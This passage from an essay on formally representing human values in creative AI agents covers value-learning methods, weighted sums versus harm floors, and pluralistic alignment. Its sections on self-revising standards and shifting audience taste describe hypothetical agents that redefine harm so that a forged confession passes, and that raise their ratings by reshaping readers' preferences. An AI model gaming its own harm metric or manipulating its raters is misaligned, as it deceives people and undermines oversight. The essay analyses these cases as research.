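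Most of the AI's suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so the chart probably worked by reminding people that an AI can have a point of view. Gao and colleagues measured how much AI text people used, not what they believed afterwards, so their result is consistent with the failure of warnings in the attitude experiments. A writer might accept fewer suggestions and still absorb the opinions in the ones they read.

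## What a formal account of values would have to settle

Gao and colleagues showed people a chart of values, but the chart was not connected to how the AI chose its words. Researchers working on "value-aware agents" give an agent an explicit representation of human values and have it use that representation to choose its actions. Their work comes from research on multi-agent systems, not computational creativity, but it offers the most developed formal account of values that could be applied to creative agents.

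### What a value means and how much it matters

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two things that a single score mixes together. An alignment function, A, measures how far an outcome e serves one value. The list of these functions for all m relevant values is the grounding function:

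G(e) = (A₁(e), …, Aₘ(e))

A value system then ranks outcomes by combining the numbers. In the simplest version, it is a weighted sum:

score(e) = w₁A₁(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e)

Everyone in a society shares the grounding function, while each person has their own weights, w.

Their example is a driver choosing between two routes. The city-centre route scores −1.8 for efficiency, which measures time, and −2.0 for sustainability, which measures fuel. The highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the centre and −5.4 for the highway. She takes the highway, although it is slower and she cares more about time, because the fuel saving outweighs the delay.

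The weights only make sense for particular units. If the designer measured time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double, the totals would become −9.2 and −9.6, and the same weights would send her through the centre.

### Learning the meanings and the weights

To learn both parts, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a multi-objective Markov decision process, which gives the agent a separate reward for each value at every step. A trajectory's alignment with a value is the sum of that value's rewards across all its steps.

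Watching experts would not be enough to learn what a value means. If an expert always chooses action a, an observer learns that a beats b and c, but not whether b beats c. The method therefore asks people to compare pairs of trajectories, τ and τ′, on one value at a time and to say by how much one is better:

y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′))

A y of 0.5 means the two are equally good. Comparing the highway with the city centre on sustainability gives a y of about 0.69. Where people can't give exact answers, the designer can estimate y from ratings on a scale. A neural network then adjusts its rewards until they reproduce the comparisons.

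The program infers a person's weights from their observed actions. It starts with a guess, predicts how someone with those weights would behave, and compares how often the real and simulated person take each action in each situation. It then corrects the weights and repeats the process.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning building balance professionalism, which means following good practice, against proximity, which means saving lives at any risk. In the other, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network. The table shows how often the learned and true versions agreed about which of two random trajectories was better, across simulated agents with different weights:

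| Test | Values | Pairs compared in training | Agreement with learned meanings and true weights | Agreement with learned meanings and learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | Professionalism, proximity | 10,000 | 98.7–99.5% | 99.2–99.6% |
| Roads | Sustainability, comfort, efficiency | 7,000 | 100% | 95.0–99.8% |

The method sometimes predicted drivers' choices well while getting their values wrong. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The two sets of weights produced nearly the same routes because fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights explain the same behaviour.

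These are good results for agents that satisfy the method's assumptions, as the simulated agents were designed to do. The program also had direct access to the agents' decision rules when it learned their weights. With people, it would have to estimate those rules from a limited record of their actions.

### What a creative agent would need

None of these experiments involved making anything. To apply the method to the letter-writing program, a designer would first need a list of values, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume already exists. The designer would also have to decide what people should compare. People could read two letters and judge which is better written, but not which does harm, so each trajectory would have to include what happens after the letter is released.

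Adding up rewards works better for fuel use than for poetry, because a poem's last line can redeem or ruin the rest. The designer could give the whole reward at the final step, but the agent would then get no guidance along the way. Novelty is also difficult to reward, because the description of the current state would have to include everything that the agent and others have already made.

The method also rules out negative weights, so it can represent a person who is indifferent to a value but not one who wants less of it. A photographer who wants a harsh, ugly picture of a flooded street, for example, wants less of what most people call beauty. The designer could add harshness to the list as a separate value, but someone would have to think of it first.

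The most doubtful assumption for art is that people agree about what each value means and differ only over its importance. This is plausible in medicine, where professionals have largely settled what patient autonomy involves. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives a case where it fails. Two people appeal to the same value, the good of the community, but one defends a polluting factory because it provides jobs and the other opposes it because it pollutes. Two critics who both prize originality may also disagree about which paintings are original, and changing the weight given to originality would not capture their dispute.

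A language model might supply some of the scores. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) uses one to estimate how much an agent's plans serve values such as hedonism and stewardship, and keeps the agent's preferences in separate weights. The estimates matched human judgement well in a study with 13 participants. They would be less reliable for art if the model had learned the same average taste as aesthetic predictors.

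### Weights, rankings and floors

Even perfect scores would not determine what the agent should do. Suppose the letter-writing program has three candidate letters. A is the scientist's forged confession, not marked as fiction. B is a confession to a lesser fault, with a printed line identifying it as fiction. C is a routine letter of thanks.

| Candidate | Novelty | Quality | Avoidance of harm | Total, equal weights | Total, weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 | Floor of 0.95 on avoidance of harm |
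|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.79 | Excluded |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.67 | Excluded |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.56 | Allowed |

B scores highest with equal weights, and A scores highest with weights that favour novelty and quality. Only C meets a floor of 0.95 on avoidance of harm. Choosing between a weighted sum and a floor is therefore a value judgement, as is choosing the weights.

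A weighted sum lets novelty make up for harm. With the weights that choose A, a letter that goes from harmless to as harmful as possible loses 0.1, which an extra 0.2 of novelty would offset. With a floor, no amount of novelty can make up for falling below the limit. But the floor accepts 0.95 and rejects 0.94, although nobody can measure harm that finely. If the designer lowered it to 0.85, B would pass and would win under either set of weights.

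Another option is to rank the values strictly. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* presents algorithms that maximise one reward, then maximise the next without giving up any of the first, and so on. With avoidance of harm at the top, the program chooses C, and would still do so if B scored 0.999. With novelty at the top, it chooses A. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) design environments in which an agent is guaranteed to learn behaviour that respects several moral values while it pursues its own objective. Their simulated car behaves differently depending on how they order safety, comfort and reaching its destination. The method guarantees that the agent follows the order it is given, but someone still has to choose that order.

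In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza allow designers to mix these forms. A designer can represent a value either as situations that must always or never occur, or as an indicator that the system should improve. In traffic control, a designer could forbid gridlock and treat the number of accidents as a score to reduce. For the letters, a designer might forbid unmarked documents that could pass as genuine and score everything else.

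Hard limits have drawbacks even when they are in the right place. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* reports that, in a toy problem about carrying breakable bottles, an agent finished the task faster with a cautious but flexible trade-off than with a rule that secured a set level of safety before considering performance. In a creative agent, a hard limit may reduce novelty instead of speed. If the letter-writing program also required a novelty of at least 0.5, it would have nothing to release under the floor of 0.95.

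### Artefacts unlike anything people have judged

Whatever form the designer chooses, the scores come from past cases. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, under ideal training, the learned reward for a value differs from the true one only by a constant on the trajectories people compared. The proof doesn't extend to other trajectories unless the reward has a simple form. If the reward is a weighted sum of three known features, as in the road test, comparisons among four well-chosen routes can be enough to recover it for every route. But a creative agent may produce something whose most important feature nobody recorded.

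Correlated values then become dangerous because they can hide wrong weights. The wrong weights did no damage on the Shanghai roads because saving time usually saved fuel. A new road that was fast but wasted fuel would have exposed the error. Similarly, if every well-written letter in the training data was also honest, the program couldn't learn from the data which quality readers cared about. An agent that searches for novelty is likely to find cases that have one quality without the other.

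Knowing why people value something would help, and *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a single utility function loses this information. In its example, Miriam values vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. A program that learns only that she likes vaccination can't infer that she would welcome another way to stay healthy. Similarly, if a program learns only that people like a printed line on invented letters, it might put the line in pale grey on the back. If it also knew that the line is there to prevent deception, it could infer that a faint line on the back wouldn't do that.

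Until programs can learn such reasons reliably, the obvious safeguard is to send unfamiliar artefacts to a person. A more creative agent produces more unfamiliar work, so reviewers would have more to check. They are also least reliable when judging unfamiliar art, as Picasso's friends showed. They are probably better at judging harm, because they can ask who would believe the letter and what that person would then do. Reviewers could therefore have the power to stop a work for its likely effects but not for its style.

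### When the agent rewrites its own standard

Transformational creativity, the deepest kind in Boden's account, changes the rules of a style, which may include the standard of value. Researchers have formalised this change in several ways. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) counts a change in an agent's hypothesis as transformational whenever it occurs as the agent's experience grows. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) describes a song-writing system by Toivanen and colleagues in which higher-level modules modify the constraints on the songs. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) notes that a search may be held back by a bias, for instance in the evaluation function, rather than a hard constraint.

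In the Creative Systems Framework, an agent transforms itself by searching among sets of rules, each containing an evaluation function. Lahikainen and colleagues explain that Wiggins suggested counting a change as valuable if it gives the agent access to new concepts that score well under a fixed evaluation function. This works for changes to the agent's style or search method. But if the evaluation function changes, the agent must judge the change by the old function, the new one or some third standard.

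Each option has a drawback. The most radical changes tend to fail the old standard. Any change can pass the new one, because an agent could adopt a function that gives all its work full marks. A third standard needs its own justification, which leads to the same regress as in Ventura and Gates's levels of ethics.

In *Aspects of Self-awareness*, Linkola, Kantosalo and colleagues model the kinds of awareness a system might have of its own creative process. An agent with such awareness could predict what it would make under a new standard, but it would still need a reason to want that result.

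A designer could instead fix part of the evaluation and let the program revise the rest. The grounding function makes this easier than a single score does, because it already separates novelty, quality and harm. The program could then revise its standard for a good letter while its limit on harm stayed fixed.

But fixing the floor is not enough if the program can change what counts as harm, so a limit that works has to protect the definition of harm as well as its weight. Suppose the program counts a letter as harmful only if a reader complains. Deceived readers don't complain, so the forged confession's score for avoiding harm might rise from 0.2 to 0.96. The confession would then clear the unchanged floor and, with equal weights, win with a total of 0.89.

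Fixed limits also preserve their designers' mistakes. Designers living under a king who punished satire, for example, might have listed mockery of the crown as a harm, and the agent could never revise that rule. Letting people approve changes to the fixed part would allow corrections but take away some of the agent's creative autonomy. That loss seems acceptable for rules about harm, such as the definition of deception, because the agent could still change its aesthetic preferences, such as its view of rhyme, without permission.

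### When new work changes what people value

People's standards change too, as they did for Van Gogh's paintings, and sometimes the work they are judging causes the change. Tzeng and Dignum describe values and behaviour as shaping each other. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of training data can't reflect these changes as they happen.

The natural remedy is to keep asking people and updating the scores, but the designer has to choose how quickly to update. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of an employee who values honesty but temporarily withholds information from a client on her manager's instructions. An agent that updated quickly would conclude that she had stopped caring about honesty. One that updated slowly would allow for the lapse, but would also be slow to notice a real change in her values.

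Continual updating also lets the agent succeed by changing people. Suppose readers rate a program's bleak stories 0.4 and its cheerful ones 0.8. The program can raise its average by writing cheerful stories, or by publishing so many bleak ones that readers come to rate them 0.9. Nobody could tell from the ratings alone whether readers had discovered something valuable or had got used to what they were given. Artists also teach audiences to like new things, so banning influence would rule out much of what people want from art.

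One safeguard is to compare the ratings with those of people who haven't seen the agent's work. If only its regular readers' ratings have changed, the agent is probably the cause. The comparison costs money and becomes impossible once nearly everyone has seen the work. It also doesn't show whether the change was for the better, which people would have to decide by reflecting on how their taste had changed and whether they were glad of it.

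### Several value systems side by side

At any one time, people also disagree. Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, present separate rewards as a tool for pluralistic alignment, or alignment with people who hold different values. The agent can keep one set of meanings and apply different weights for different people.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups. Its program assigns each person to the value system that best predicts that person's choices, adjusts the weights and the shared meanings to fit, and repeats. Meanwhile, it learns a way of behaving for each group and asks people to compare examples of that behaviour. An earlier method, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), handled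 only single decisions.

The researchers tested the newer program on two simulated societies. The first had 15 firefighters with five value systems. The program usually found four groups, whose value systems matched 96.8% of the members' preferences between pairs of trajectories. The second had 28 agents with 14 value systems for driving a car. The program found four to six groups, whose value systems matched 90.8% of the members' preferences.

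Fewer groups are easier to understand and serve, but some people end up in a group that doesn't fit them. Average accuracy can hide this. If the program predicted nine people perfectly and got every preference of a tenth person wrong, it would still score 90%. In art, that tenth person might be the only one who likes work that will be widely admired in thirty years.

Separate value systems suit work made for one person. A story generator, for example, can write a bleak ending for one reader and a happy one for another. But separate systems don't settle what to do when the work affects other people, such as a mural that a whole town will see or a forged letter that deceives someone other than the person who requested it.

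For such cases, Tzeng and Dignum argue that multi-agent systems are the right framework, because agents that represent different people can negotiate. Their example is a city plan that planners, developers, residents and campaigners discuss and revise. One reason to agree is that negotiation can reach compromises that no weighted sum of values would select. Suppose half of a town cares only about novelty in a mural and the other half only about familiarity. Design X scores 1 for novelty and 0 for familiarity, Y scores 0 and 1, and Z scores 0.45 for both. With weights that add up to 1, Z always totals 0.45, while either X or Y totals at least 0.5. Yet representatives of both halves might settle on Z to avoid the risk of getting nothing, and a rule that protects the worse-off half would also select it.

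A formal account doesn't remove the choice of how to combine people's values, which Tzeng and Dignum themselves call a normative problem and not merely one of optimisation. Somebody has to choose between a majority vote, a veto and a rule that favours the worse off, and decide who gets a representative. For online systems, Noriega and Plaza list the owner, the builder and the users as stakeholders, and ask them to agree on the values while also judging the result by their own. Historians deceived by a forged letter belong to none of these groups, so the three could unanimously approve the forgery.

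Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, observe that no unified framework of values exists, because cultures and uses differ. They arrange values in levels, where universal values constrain those of nations and industries, which constrain those of organisations. A creative agent could take its limits on harm from the universal level and vary its style according to the lower levels. But the scheme leaves out the values of individuals, and many disagreements about art are between individuals.

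### Value that resists formal statement

All these methods assume that a value system can rank any two outcomes or call them equal, but some comparisons in art don't seem to work that way. A listener may be unable to say whether a fugue is better than a painting. If she thought them exactly equal, a slightly better performance of the fugue should make her prefer it, but she may be just as undecided afterwards. The two works are then neither equal nor ranked for her, and a y of 0.5 would misrepresent her judgment. Tzeng and Dignum report no consensus on how to model values that can't be measured against each other.

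Artistic merit also depends heavily on context. A clumsy line may spoil one sonnet and make another sound sincere, so a rule that always rewards or always penalises clumsiness will be wrong about one of them. People often recognise that a line is right but cannot state a principle that covers the next case.

Supporters of formal methods can reply that learning from comparisons never required a stated principle. A critic only has to say which of two sonnets is better, and a neural network can learn the pattern, including how context affects it. This is a good answer to the problem of clumsy lines, but it gives up part of what made explicit values attractive. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that a neural network would be much harder to interpret than their weighted sum. They suggest keeping simple weights that change under stated conditions, so that a driver could give sustainability more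 weight in crowded districts, for example. Art has far more conditions than a road network, and a new style may create some that nobody has listed.

The argument also doesn't apply equally to every value. "Readers must be able to tell that this letter is invented" is much easier to state and check than "this letter is moving". A designer could write formal limits for deception and danger and leave artistic merit to people's comparisons, without claiming to define it. People would still dispute where artistic merit ends and harm begins, and Helliwell doubts that anyone can draw that line clearly.
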